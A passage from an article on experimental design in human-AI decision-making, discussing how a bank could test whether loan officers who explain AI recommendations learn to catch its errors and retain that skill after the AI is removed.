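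The pool of recommendations needs to include enough wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues used 64 cars, and the AI misjudged 16 of them. People rejected its errors more often when its verdicts on the photographs and specifications disagreed (46.5%) than when the verdicts agreed (31.2%). The study had 240 participants, but this comparison used only eight errors of each kind, and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

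### Testing officers later without the system

If the bank wants officers to learn from explaining, it has to test them after the AI's help is removed. Peh and colleagues cite experiments in which students scored higher when they could consult their books but did no better than other students on a later test. Buçinca and colleagues' contrast experiment tested people without the AI, but immediately afterwards, so it can't show how long the learning lasted.

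The bank could bring all the groups back a month later and give them new applications without recommendations. It could calculate *d′* from how often they approve borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. If the officers who had written explanations scored higher than the summary group, that would suggest that explaining had taught them something about lending. To find out whether officers had learned how the system behaves, the bank could have them predict its recommendations on other applications. Prediction is the skill the bank wants to measure here, although it is a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

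Officers should also review a further set of applications with recommendations but without the question. If those who used to explain are better than the others at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, they may have kept the habit of checking. If they improved only while they had to write explanations, the bank will have to keep asking the question and paying for the time it takes.
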